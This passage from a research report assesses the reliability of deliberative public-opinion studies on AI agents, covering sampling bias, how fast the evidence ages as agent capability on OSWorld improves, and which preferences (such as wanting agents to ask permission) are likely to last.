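The Global Dialogues avoid some of these problems because the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs them and writes its own summaries. But it developed the sixth round in close partnership with the industry-wide forum, so the firms' interests may have affected which tradeoffs it asked about.

The study's main weaknesses are that its participants sign up for online research and barely discuss anything with each other. Random error is small for the sample as a whole, at about 2.5 percentage points either way for the finding that eight in ten people prefer agents to ask permission in high-stakes settings. People who never join research panels may think differently, which is a bigger concern than random error.

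That danger affects some findings much more than others. Suppose people like the participants make up only half of the world's adults, and 80% of them want to be asked. A majority of all adults would still want to be asked if more than 20% of the other half agreed, which seems likely. But the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round found that 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and that share could easily be 30% or 45% in the wider population. The large majorities from the sixth round are therefore fairly safe as rough descriptions of first reactions, but not as exact percentages.

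### How quickly the evidence ages

The 2024 forum was held more than two years ago, and the two 2025 forums just over a year ago. Agents have improved greatly since then. According to Stark Insider (2026), Stanford's AI Index put their success rate on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, at roughly 66%, up from 12%. That means three or four failures in every ten tasks, down from about nine. Those figures date from April 2026, and agents have improved further since.

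OSWorld counts unfinished tasks, not harmful mistakes. An agent that gives up halfway through a booking may do its user no harm, while one that finishes can buy the wrong ticket. Better agents could therefore make people less worried about errors while exposing them to larger losses when one occurs.

Opinions that depended on agents being unreliable or unfamiliar are the most likely to have changed. Participants in the industry-wide forum were cautious about medical and financial tasks, and some may feel differently after a year of watching an agent pay bills correctly. Others may have become more cautious after a bad experience. The briefing material described the agents of its time, so it can't show how opinions have changed since.

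Preferences that rest on other people's rights should last longer. A friend who receives an apology has the same reason to want to know that an agent wrote it, however well the agent writes. The American glasses forum offers some support for this, because participants' final answers hardly changed after they were asked to imagine the world ten years ahead. But they were imagining a future with more glasses, and their answers might change if they lived with better ones.

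The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says in its account of the industry-wide forum that the 2026 forum will cover a wider range of subjects. New proposals would fill some of the gaps in the list. The lab would also need to repeat some of the 2025 proposals word for word, in the same two countries, to find out whether opinion has changed as the technology has changed.
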